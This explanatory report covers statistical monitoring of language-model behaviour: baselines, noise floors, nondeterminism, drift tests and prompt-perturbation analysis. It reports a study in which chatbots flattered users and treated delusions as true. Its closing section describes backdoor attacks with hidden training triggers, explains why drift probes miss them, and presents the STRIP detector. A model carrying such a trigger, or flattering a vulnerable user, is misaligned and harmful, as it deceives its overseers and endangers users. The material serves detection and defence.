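# Monitoring AI behaviour as a statistical distribution: baselines, input noise and drift detection

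## What it means to treat a model's answers as a distribution

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. The possible answers to a given input, together with their probabilities, form the model's output distribution for that input, and each answer it gives is one draw from that distribution.

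A language model can give different answers to the same question on two days without having changed, whereas a calculator that did this would be broken. Detecting a change in a model therefore requires a baseline, which is a measured record of the model's normal behaviour and its spread, and a rule for deciding when new answers fall too far outside it. The aim is to detect drift, a lasting change in the output distribution, whatever its cause and whether or not it does harm. Developers who build products on hosted models care about drift because a provider can alter a model without renaming it. Safety evaluators care because their results describe the model they tested, which may no longer be the one in use.

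### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to detect such a change. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which ran ChatGPT at the time and are now long out of date. The researchers sent both versions of each model the same questions through OpenAI's programming interface (API) at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks the next token; at zero it always picks the most likely one.

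In the first version of the paper, according to The Decoder's *Study shows evidence of degradation in ChatGPT's performance since March*, GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The share of its replies to 50 easy programming problems that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. James Zou, one of the three researchers, was more careful than the journalists who asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, he called it very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

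In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed out that all 500 test numbers were prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores zero, though neither can do the task. They then tried 500 composite numbers. The March GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, the June GPT-4 called nearly all of them composite, and GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. They concluded that no version could really test for primes and that only the default guess had changed. They distinguished capability, which a model acquires in its long and expensive initial training, from behaviour, which developers regularly alter through cheaper further training (fine-tuning). In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said there was no evidence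 of lost capability, but that behaviour had changed for certain prompts.

Chen and colleagues revised the paper and added 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell between March and June, but by less than before, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 labelled almost 99% of the 1,000 numbers composite, which earns about 50% on a half-and-half set regardless of ability. This supports the critics' account, but the March result fits it less well. If the 97.6% on primes still held, a score of 84.0% overall means that the March version got about 70% of the composites right, so it was far from calling everything prime. The most likely explanation is that the two teams used different composites, and that the March GPT-4 could identify the easy ones but guessed on the hard ones. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with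 a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even.

The replies also became much shorter. The prompt told the model to think step by step, and the March GPT-4 did, in replies averaging 638 characters. The June replies averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of a bare "[No]". The step-by-step instruction raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made no difference in June. The June version no longer wrote out its steps, and its accuracy on easy numbers also fell. Whether that counts as a lost ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined.

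The apparent collapse in coding performance disappears more completely when the same replies are scored differently. The June GPT-4 wrapped its programs in the quotation marks that make a chat window display text as code, and the automatic judge rejected anything that was not pure Python. When Chen and colleagues stripped out the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, against 52% in March. That is 35 problems against 26, an improvement that chance could plausibly produce.

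Neither side disputed that GPT-4's answers had changed. The critics themselves stressed that if the extra quotation marks broke a developer's product, it was broken whichever side was right. In this report's terms, the 2023 comparison showed drift but did not clearly establish what kind.

### The noise floor

Comparing the March and June versions doesn't show how much answers vary between runs of the same version. Chen and colleagues measured this for one task, a survey of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. GPT-3.5's answers changed on 27% of the questions between March and June, while two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%.

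The two small figures are the noise floor, the difference between two samples of an unchanged model. The 27% change between versions was almost four times the larger of the two floors, so GPT-3.5's opinions really had changed. If the floor had been 25%, the same result would have meant next to nothing. The June version was also two and a half times as inconsistent as the March one, and an average score can stay the same despite such a change.

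On a medical licensing exam, by contrast, the paper reports no rerun. GPT-4's score fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between versions, and 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of those changes come from drift and some from ordinary variation, but nobody can now tell how many come from each.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) makes a routine step of the null test, which means sampling the same model twice and measuring the difference, which should be zero. Kaplan calls the 2.8% and 7.0% the closest published counterpart of this test. Kaplan ran it on 40 model configurations, with 180 questions about whether a model would expand its own resources. Two samples of one configuration typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a 3-point change measured with this set-up is not yet evidence that a model has changed.

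### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Much of the variation is deliberate. If the model gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the software picks that token with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidate tokens have scores that differ by 1, a model sampling at temperature 1 picks the higher-scoring token about 73% of the time. At temperature 0.1, it picks the lower-scoring one only about once in 22,000 times, and that probability approaches zero as the temperature does. One would therefore expect a model at temperature zero to give exactly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt.

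Hosted models mostly do not give the same answer every time they receive the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts 20 or 30 times each and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature zero the result was 0.24 for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Over 30 runs, that is about seven and three different answers respectively, where a perfectly repeatable model would give one. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new answer for both models. The study is small and its measure counts any change of wording as a new answer, but it gives a sense of how much answers can vary.

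The cause lies in how computers add. They store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote with Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, rejects, for language models, the common explanation that graphics chips add in an unpredictable order because their thousands of cores finish at slightly different moments. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on one such chip gives results that are identical to the last bit.

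To use the hardware efficiently, a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch and computes them in one pass. The batch size varies with how busy the server is, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for small and large batches. So the same request goes through slightly different arithmetic depending on how many other people are using the service at that moment, and the scores differ in their last digits. Usually this has no effect. But when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and that choice then affects every later token.

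Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab sampled 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero from an open model with 235 billion parameters. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 wrote "New York City". The other differences appeared later in the texts. With kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

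*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that, across several models and types of chip, numerical noise had a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between about 0.2 and 0.8. Answers are therefore more stable on questions where the model's next word is nearly certain, which is one reason why a noise floor measured on one set of questions does not carry over to another.

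Batching does not explain all of the variation either. Nicholson ran Llama locally, one request at a time, and still saw some. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) suggests a possible cause. Servers keep intermediate results for text they have recently processed, and reusing them also changes the arithmetic, even for a request that runs alone.

Providers could remove much of this noise, but their servers would run more slowly. In the tests of *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. *LLM-42* suggests this slowdown as a reason repeatable serving is largely confined to debugging. Anyone who monitors a hosted model from outside should expect noise at every temperature and measure it.

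### Testing for a difference

Suppose a monitor asks a model the same yes-or-no question ten times one day and ten times the next. The model answers yes nine times on the first day and four times on the second. Has the model changed?

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of observations could come from the same distribution. It starts from a null hypothesis, here that nothing has changed, and calculates how surprising the data would be if that were true. The permutation test does this with almost no assumptions. If nothing has changed, the labels "first day" and "second day" are arbitrary, so the test pools the 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and records the difference between the groups. It repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

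When 13 of the 20 answers are yes, reshuffling them between the two days produces a gap of five or more yeses about 5.7% of the time. This p-value is above the usual 5% threshold for reporting a change, so the monitor doesn't report one, even though the observed share of yeses fell from 90% to 40%. If the monitor had asked 20 times a day and got 18 yeses and then 8, the same proportions, the p-value would have been about 0.2%.

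A test's power is the chance that it detects a real change of a given size. If the model's true rate of yeses fell from 90% to 40%, the ten-a-day design would detect the change only about 47% of the time, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model hasn't changed. It is more useful to state a design's minimum detectable drift, which is the smallest change it would detect 80% of the time. Under the usual assumptions, as Kaplan sets out, this equals 2.8 standard errors, and halving it takes four times as many questions.

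Commercial tools tend to use other measures, and *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes two standard ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits quantities such as answer length and measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The Population Stability Index suits categories. It multiplies the change in each category's share by the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares, then adds up the results. For nine yeses against four, the index is 1.3. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a major shift, so a tool using that rule would flag a change that the permutation test did not. The index doesn't account for the number of answers behind the percentages. That may not matter much with large volumes of traffic, but it can make the index badly misleading with a few dozen probes.

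### An hourly test over a year

By design, a test with a 5% threshold indicates a change in 5% of cases where there is none. This false alarm rate becomes visible only over many tests. Kaplan's null tests matched it, with 2 of the 40 comparisons of a model with itself appearing to show a difference.

A monitor that runs this test every hour runs it 8,760 times a year. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it will report about 438 changes a year in a model that nobody has touched, more than one a day. If the tests are independent, 71% of days will have at least one false alarm. If the tests all compare new answers with the same stored baseline, the expected number is still 438, but the alarms come in clusters, because a slightly unrepresentative baseline sample makes every later hour's answers look slightly different.

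Watching more models multiplies the problem. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, followed 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, an endpoint being one network address at which a provider serves one named model. A plain 5% test on each would produce nearly 83,000 false alarms a year. (They looked for jumps in the size of the measured difference instead.)

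A monitor's false alarm rate means little unless one knows how often the test runs. To get down to one false alarm a year on a single endpoint, the threshold has to drop from 5% to about 0.011%. At that threshold, the test misses many real changes it would have caught at 5%, unless it uses more samples each time. One can also require several alarms in a row, which delays detection, or use a test that stays valid however long it runs and whenever one stops.

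### What exactly has drifted

The hardest part is often working out what an alarm refers to, as a retest of ChatGPT-5 shows. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied whether chatbots encourage delusional thinking. A second AI model played a suggestible user in 20-turn conversations that began with one of 14 opening messages. Graders scored each reply for good behaviour, such as pushing back or referring the user to help, and for bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. For ChatGPT-5, the researchers compared their results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, which had used the same API endpoint, the same 14 openings and an AI grader. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October the balance had reversed, and human graders gave the October conversations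 5.05 points per turn for good behaviour and 1.95 for bad.

Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and nobody ran the August test twice to measure how much scores vary between identical runs. But the older ChatGPT-4o serves as a control, because it scored about the same on both dates with the same openings. If the grader or the simulated user had changed, its scores should have moved too, so the reversal looks real. It is less alarming than the paper makes it sound by describing the version as "remaining the same", because OpenAI's documentation says the endpoint, gpt-5-chat-latest, leads to whatever version ChatGPT currently uses.

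These conversations are probes, fixed inputs sent repeatedly to measure behaviour. The alternative is to monitor live traffic, the requests real users send. Probes keep the input constant, which makes changes in behaviour easier to see, but they cover only the situations their designer thought of and the route they are sent through, such as the API or the chat window. Kirgis and colleagues measured the effect of the route by having research assistants paste the same kind of conversation into the ordinary chat window. ChatGPT-4o scored 7.40 for bad behaviour per turn there, against 12.70 through the API, and referred users to help about 40 times as often. The chat product may add instructions and safety filters that the API leaves out. A monitor that sent probes only through the API would have had a precise baseline for a route few people were using.

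Drift can enter at three points. The provider may fine-tune or replace the model. It may also change the system that serves the model: its standing instructions, filters, numerical precision or chips. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers make both kinds of change without changing the endpoint's address. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. Finally, users may start sending the model different inputs. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists this alongside silent updates by the provider, and adds that ordinary error monitoring misses both because every request still succeeds.

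A change in the inputs can look exactly like a change in the model. Suppose a model refuses 2% of cooking questions and 40% of medical ones. If medical questions make up a tenth of the traffic and cooking questions the rest, it refuses 5.8% of all requests. If the medical share rises to a fifth, it refuses 9.6%, even though the output distribution for each question is unchanged. Fixed probes would correctly show no change. When the answers to the probes do shift, the cause must be the model or the serving system, but it is very hard to tell which from outside. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to, reasoning that any systematic difference can disrupt an application or a research result. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) likewise counts any change of configuration under an unchanged label as drift, and treats the covert substitution of another model as a separate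 problem with its own methods. If the answers to live traffic shift while the answers to the probes do not, the users have probably changed, unless the model has changed in an area the probes do not cover.

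## Measuring how small changes to a prompt shift the answers

A fixed probe gives a baseline only for its exact wording. Users ask for the same thing in many different words, and a model may answer one wording reliably and another erratically. An input perturbation is a small change to a prompt, such as a synonym, a typing error or an added sentence. One can measure how far the model's answers shift in response. The method resembles drift detection, except that it compares answers to two prompts on the same date instead of answers to one prompt on two dates.

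### One answer before and one after

A model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another, so measuring the effect of a prompt change requires knowing how much they vary without it. *LLMbench* (2026), which describes software for comparing model outputs, includes an example that compares single answers. Adding a full stop to a prompt produced an answer with 33% overlap with the original answer, and adding "step by step" produced one with 41%. The full stop seems to matter more than the instruction, but unless one knows how much a second answer to the unchanged prompt would have differed from the first, the whole effect could be noise.

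Suppose a model asked about a fever advises seeing a doctor 80% of the time and resting at home 20% of the time. Two answers to the same prompt will then conflict 32% of the time. Now suppose a slight rewording reverses the proportions. An answer to the original prompt and an answer to the reworded one will conflict 68% of the time. A single comparison therefore misses the reversal about a third of the time, and suggests a change just as often when there is none.

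A professional prompt writer interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts in ChatGPT by hand, hundreds of times, to find the rarer answers.

### From two samples of answers to a p-value

In *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024) proposed comparing whole samples of answers, a method they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. It needs no access to the model's internals, only the ability to query the model many times.

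The first step is to sample $k$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ to the original prompt and $k$ answers $y'_1, \dots, y'_k$ to the perturbed one. An embedding model then turns each answer into a long list of numbers $e(y)$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

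$$s(y_i, y_j) = \frac{e(y_i)\cdot e(y_j)}{\|e(y_i)\|\,\|e(y_j)\|}$$

Next come two collections of scores, one for pairs within the original sample and one for pairs that cross between the samples:

$$P_0 = \{s(y_i, y_j) : i<j\}, \qquad P_1 = \{s(y_i, y'_j) : 1 \le i,j \le k\}$$

$P_0$ shows how much answers to the unchanged prompt differ among themselves, so it plays the part of the noise floor. If the perturbation does nothing, $P_1$ should look like $P_0$. The effect size $\omega$ measures how different they are, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

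$$\omega = \tfrac12 D(P_0\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D(P_1\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P_0+P_1), \qquad D(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}$$

With logarithms to base 2, $\omega$ is 0 when the two collections match and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Finally, a permutation test recomputes $\omega$ for $B$ random splits of the pooled answers. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random splits with } \omega \text{ at least as large as observed}}{1+B}$$

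Suppose each version of the fever question gets ten answers, and eight recommend a doctor before the rewording but two do after it. To keep the arithmetic simple, two answers score 0.9 for similarity if they give the same advice and 0.6 if they don't. In the original sample, 29 of the 45 pairs agree (64%), compared with 32 of the 100 pairs between the samples (32%). The average similarity is 0.79 within the original sample and 0.70 between the samples, and $\omega$ is 0.077. The p-value is about 2.3%, the share of all possible splits of the 20 answers into two groups of ten that give an $\omega$ at least as large. With only five answers to each prompt, in the same proportions, it would be about 21%.

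The test has to shuffle the answers, not the similarity scores. The 2024 version shuffled the scores, but *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) shuffles the answers instead, because scores that share an answer are correlated. In the fever example, 20 answers produce 145 scores, and treating them as independent would give a p-value below 0.1%, far lower than the data justify.

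### Doctors, comedians and other roles

For their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues put a role in front of a healthcare question, such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four other roles (comedian, child, robot from the future, reviewer for an AI conference) to shift them. With GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the answers shifted significantly at the 5% level in none of the eight tests of medical roles and in five of the eight tests of other roles. With seven smaller models, there was no such pattern, as the shift was significant in 7 of 28 tests of medical roles and 6 of 28 tests of other roles. The researchers concluded that smaller models are less robust.

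That generalisation does not fit every model. Llama 3.1 8B's answers shifted significantly for three of the non-medical roles and none of the medical ones, which is closer to the expected pattern than GPT-4's results. Phi-3-mini's answers did not shift significantly for any role. The experiment also ran 72 tests without correcting the thresholds for multiple comparisons, so three or four of its 18 significant results are probably false alarms.

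The larger problem is that a non-significant result, such as the one for adding "Act as a doctor", is weak evidence that the answers stayed the same. Rauba and colleagues do not state how many answers they sampled per prompt. In another experiment, they kept the prompt fixed and replaced GPT-4 with other models. Only two, SmolLM and Llama 3.1, gave significantly different answers. Different models certainly have different output distributions, so the test must have missed the differences for the other models, either because the samples were too small or because the similarity scores were too coarse.

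The effect sizes also can't be interpreted on their own. Non-significant values in the role experiment ranged from 0.12 to 0.28, because two finite samples never match exactly. In this set-up, we should therefore expect an $\omega$ of roughly 0.2 even when nothing has changed.

In a further experiment, the researchers described patients and asked for advice under British guidelines on heart disease. Some changes to the description, such as a different name, should not affect the advice, while others, such as a diabetes diagnosis that moves the patient into a higher risk group, should. The researchers counted how often the test flagged changes of each kind. Phi-3 did best when false alarms were allowed on 1% of the irrelevant changes, and Mistral 7B did best at 5%. This design is more useful than the role experiment because a model that ignored every change would look perfectly robust to roles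 but would fail here.

### What the similarity score hides

The results depend heavily on how one measures similarity. With OpenAI's embedding model, three of the eight roles produced significant shifts, none of them medical. When Rauba and colleagues substituted three other embedding models, all eight roles were significant with each of them. The formula that compares $P_0$ with $P_1$ also mattered. Two roles were significant with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and all eight with the energy distance. As the researchers stress, the order of the roles stays fairly consistent, with the child and the comedian usually near the top, but whether a yes-or-no alarm goes off for a given role can depend on the choice of embedding model and formula.

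Longer prompts made the effects even harder to detect. At 600 tokens, the test detected an effect from three of the four medical roles but not from the comedian. At 800 or 900 tokens, it detected no effect from any role.

*When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters, 2025) also found that rankings change less than absolute values when the embedding model changes. It measured distances between answers to paraphrased prompts for nine models, most of them already old at the time. Average distances ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5 to 0.65 for GPT-Neo, a small model from 2021, and the order was much the same with all three embedding models. The averages have no noise floor for comparison, so part of each distance is ordinary variation between runs.

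Embeddings can also miss the most important difference between two answers. Answers that recommend 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug differ by one character and will probably score as almost identical. Counting shared words has the opposite fault, since it treats "we suggest radiation therapy" and "radiation therapy is suggested" as different answers.

The comparison of $P_0$ with $P_1$ has a less obvious gap. Suppose the ten original answers to the fever question split five and five, and after the rewording all ten recommend a doctor. Within the original sample 44% of pairs agree, and between the samples 50% do. The two collections look almost the same, and the p-value is 65%, although a permutation test on the advice itself gives about 3%. In large samples, if the share recommending a doctor goes from $a$ to $b$, agreement within the original sample exceeds agreement between the samples by

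$$(2a-1)(a-b)$$

which is zero whenever $a$ is one half, whatever $b$ is. So the method can overlook a large shift precisely when the model was undecided to begin with.

### Testing a prompt word by word

In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) extended the method to identify which words in a prompt the answers depend on. The procedure replaces one word at a time with a close synonym from GPT-4, samples answers to the altered prompt, and measures how much they shift. The published code samples 40 answers per prompt by default and uses 500 random splits. The researchers ran the procedure on eight models from the GPT-2 to GPT-4 generations at temperature 1.

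This version uses the energy distance. If $\bar d$ is the average distance between two answers (one minus their similarity), then

$$E = 2\,\bar d(Y,Y') - \bar d(Y,Y) - \bar d(Y',Y')$$

The last term, which the earlier measure lacked, accounts for the spread of the answers to the perturbed prompt. Adding it fixes the problem because, for two kinds of advice, $E$ is proportional to $(a-b)^2$, which is zero only if nothing has changed. In the example with the evenly split answers, the p-value falls from 65% to about 3%.

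In a software contract, "agreement" and "California" were among the words that moved the answers most, while "product" and "governed" moved them little. In a description of a patient with heart failure, none of the five most influential words had a significant effect, and Rauba and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model was stable. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the procedure averages the p-values of a word's synonyms. If a word has three synonyms and none of them matters, the average of three independent p-values falls below 5% only about once in 1,800 words. If one synonym changes the answers drastically and the other two have no effect, the average is typically about a third. The procedure would therefore usually miss a single dangerous substitution, which is what a hospital would want to find.

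The ranking of words by how much they matter differed between models. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two models had the same ranking, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated. The correlation was 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and 0.44 between the closest pair of models. Either the models are sensitive to different words or the rankings are mostly noise. Measuring one model twice and correlating the results would help show which.

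### Repeated, reworded and reused prompts

Nicholson's study of repeated prompts, the source of the temperature-zero figures in the previous section, also measured how answers vary when the prompt changes. It covered five kinds of request, from open-ended advice to tightly constrained translation. Nicholson replaced words with synonyms or rephrased slightly in one condition, and fed each answer back into the next prompt in another. The table gives the share of distinct answers, followed by the average word overlap between answers (words in common divided by all the words that occur in either).

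| Model and temperature | Same prompt | Reworded prompt | Previous answer reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 0 | 0.24 / 0.89 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.20 / 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0 | 0.09 / 0.97 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.10 / 0.91 |
| gpt-4o-mini, 0.7 | 0.99 / 0.52 | 1.00 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7 | 0.99 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.40 | 0.97 / 0.63 |

At temperature zero, rewording more than doubled the share of distinct answers for both models. At 0.7 that measure is not useful, because the share is already close to 1 and has little room to rise. Word overlap still falls at 0.7, but by much less. For gpt-4o-mini, rewording lowered it by 0.26 at temperature zero and by only 0.08 at 0.7. Because the same rewording is harder to detect when answers already vary a lot, a measurement of sensitivity is hard to interpret without the temperature and the noise floor.

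Nicholson writes that reusing answers reduced variability at temperature zero, which is true for gpt-4o-mini. For Llama, however, the share of distinct answers barely changed, and the overlap between answers fell from 0.97 to 0.91. At temperature 0.7, reuse made both models' answers considerably more alike, perhaps because each run had the previous text to copy from.

### Newer models

Recent measurements range from almost no sensitivity to a great deal, and much of the difference seems to come from the task. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested several models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompt conditions: no system prompt, an expert role and a constrained answer format. GPT-5's accuracy was 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4's was 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. The study also used equivalence tests, in which the null hypothesis is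 that the true difference is at least 2 percentage points. Rejecting it is therefore evidence of stability, not just a failure to find change. Both models passed all nine comparisons.

*AlienBench* (2026) gave newer models an open-ended task, describing a creature from another planet, and scored the answers for novelty. Each model answered each of five rewordings ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 with the original prompt, 6.57 with one rewording and 3.80 with another. GPT-6 Astra's average ranged from 2.13 to 5.07. Opus scored highest with the original wording, but GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher than Opus on three of the five rewordings. Ten answers per wording is a small sample, but the rewording that raised Opus's average to 6.57 raised all four models' scores by at least a point, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

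A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent's robustness to prompts as its accuracy on paraphrased tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. It measures consistency between identical runs, the noise floor, separately. But an agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 80% of the paraphrased ones gets a perfect robustness score, even though its outcome could differ between the two versions on as many as 40% of the tasks.

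In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, with 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each. Instructions with higher average scores had less spread between versions, and average score explained 70% of the variation in spread. They recommend using specialist terms and explicit directions to make answers more consistent. However, the model answered each version only once, so the spread includes both the effect of wording and the variation that would appear if the same wording were run 11 times. Scores are also capped at 100, so instructions with a very high average have little room to vary.

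### Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning

All this assumes that the two prompts mean the same thing. If they don't, different answers are correct, and it would be a mistake to call the model unstable. The rewording that raised every score in *AlienBench* uses the word "organism", which covers plants and microbes as well as animals. Another says that the being "evolved". Both wordings could reasonably change the answer. Xie and colleagues describe all five of their rewriting methods as preserving meaning, but one inserts a lot of unrelated background and another deliberately makes the instruction vaguer. In the word-by-word experiments, the suggested replacements for "accused" include "indicted", which in law is a later and more serious stage.

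*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) checked its paraphrases more carefully. One model rewrote each of 285 decision problems, and two others independently judged whether the question was still the same. The researchers dropped any pair that either judge rejected, which left 262. They then collected four answers to each paraphrase from four recent models and found no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour they were studying. This screening lowers the risk of mistaking a change in meaning for instability, but it could also remove wordings that are difficult for a model, and the judges are language models that are themselves sensitive to wording.

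### Why a detectable shift need not matter

With enough answers, a test will detect a shift too small to matter. A large shift can also have nothing to do with what the experimenter changed. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. It also changed 14.1% of its answers when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, so the first figure does not show gender bias on its own.

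They therefore compare each targeted change with a harmless paraphrase that alters about the same number of tokens. The size of the edit matters. As paraphrases went from changing 5% of the tokens to 60%, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of changed answers on one question about patient care rose from 6% to 14%.

In a second experiment, two Llama models answered three questions about each of 100 patient descriptions, under four kinds of change to the prompt. Of the 24 combinations of model, question and change, 14 shifted the answers more than repeated sampling of the unchanged prompt did. Only 2 of those 14 also shifted them more than a paraphrase did. Yang and colleagues point out that the paraphrase test was also stricter in other ways, so the better baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 to 2. If some of the paraphrases altered the meaning, the baseline was too high and hid real effects.

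The method does detect real effects. The researchers also swapped the gender in 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a man to a woman shifted Qwen3-32B's log-odds by about half a unit away from "professor" and towards "nurse", and changing a woman to a man did the reverse. The result was highly statistically significant, yet the model's actual choice changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. Statistical significance doesn't determine whether this matters in practice. The shift hardly matters for one biography, but it always favours the same side, so it might matter in a system that sorts millions of people.

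### A perturbation profile as a baseline

One can turn these measurements into a monitor. Take a fixed set of prompts and, for each, a fixed set of perturbations, some of which should change the answer and some of which should not. Measure the effect of each one. The resulting table is a perturbation profile, and it describes the model in a way that its answers to the original prompts do not. After an update, a model might give the same advice about the same patient as before but start to react to typing errors, or stop reacting to a diabetes diagnosis. Ordinary probes would show no drift in either case, while a repeat of the profile could reveal both. (A related technique applies noise to a single suspicious input to see whether its answer reacts abnormally.)

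The profile needs to be measured at least twice on the unchanged model to establish its noise floor. Otherwise, a correlation of 0.14 between two profiles could indicate either a different model or too few samples. The profile also involves many tests at once. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) used permutation tests for 320 comparisons of models' answers to puzzle variants. At a 5% threshold, about 16 would look significant by chance even if there were no real differences, so the study used a stricter threshold. Answers to paraphrases of one question also tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than answers to the same number of separate questions.

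Cost limits how often one can do this. With three synonyms for each word and 40 answers per version, a word-by-word profile of a single 100-word prompt takes about 12,000 answers, even if every comparison reuses the same 40 answers to the original. Embedding them costs only cents at the prices Rauba and colleagues list, so nearly all the expense comes from generating the answers. Running such a profile is affordable when a new model version comes out, but not every hour. A few dozen perturbations, chosen because their correct effect is known, would make a cheaper and more informative baseline than synonyms for every word.

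## Adding noise to single inputs to expose planted triggers

In a backdoor (or trojan) attack, someone who controls part of a model's training teaches it to act normally on ordinary inputs and to do something else whenever the input contains a secret trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in a prompt. However many prompts and paraphrases a tester tries, they won't contain a trigger the tester doesn't know about, so a drift monitor that relies on them won't detect the backdoor. Another approach is to perturb each input as it arrives and check whether the answer is abnormally stable or unstable.

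### Blending one image with many others

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) presented an early detector of this kind, for image classifiers, in *STRIP*. In one demonstration, they trained a small network to read handwritten digits after stamping a square in the corner of 600 training images and relabelling them all as 7. The network read 98.86% of ordinary digits correctly, slightly more than a clean network did, and classified 99.86% of the digits with the square as 7.

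STRIP blends the incoming image separately with many images drawn at random from a clean set. Blending a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 gives four ambiguous images, so the network's predictions vary. If the 8 contains the trigger square, the network predicts 7 all four times, because the trigger survives the blending and overrides everything else in the image.

The measure of this is entropy. If the network gives blended copy $n$ a probability $y_{n,i}$ of belonging to class $i$, then with $N$ copies and $M$ classes

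$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}, \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n$$

$H_n$ is 0 when the network is certain of one class, 1 when it gives two classes 50% each, and 3.3 when all ten digits are equally likely. STRIP flags inputs with a low $H$.

Gao and colleagues describe $H$ as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures the network's uncertainty about each blended copy and averages the results. If a network labelled the four blended copies 5, 3, 0 and 7 with complete confidence, $H$ would be zero and STRIP would flag a clean image. The method works because networks are usually uncertain about blended copies.

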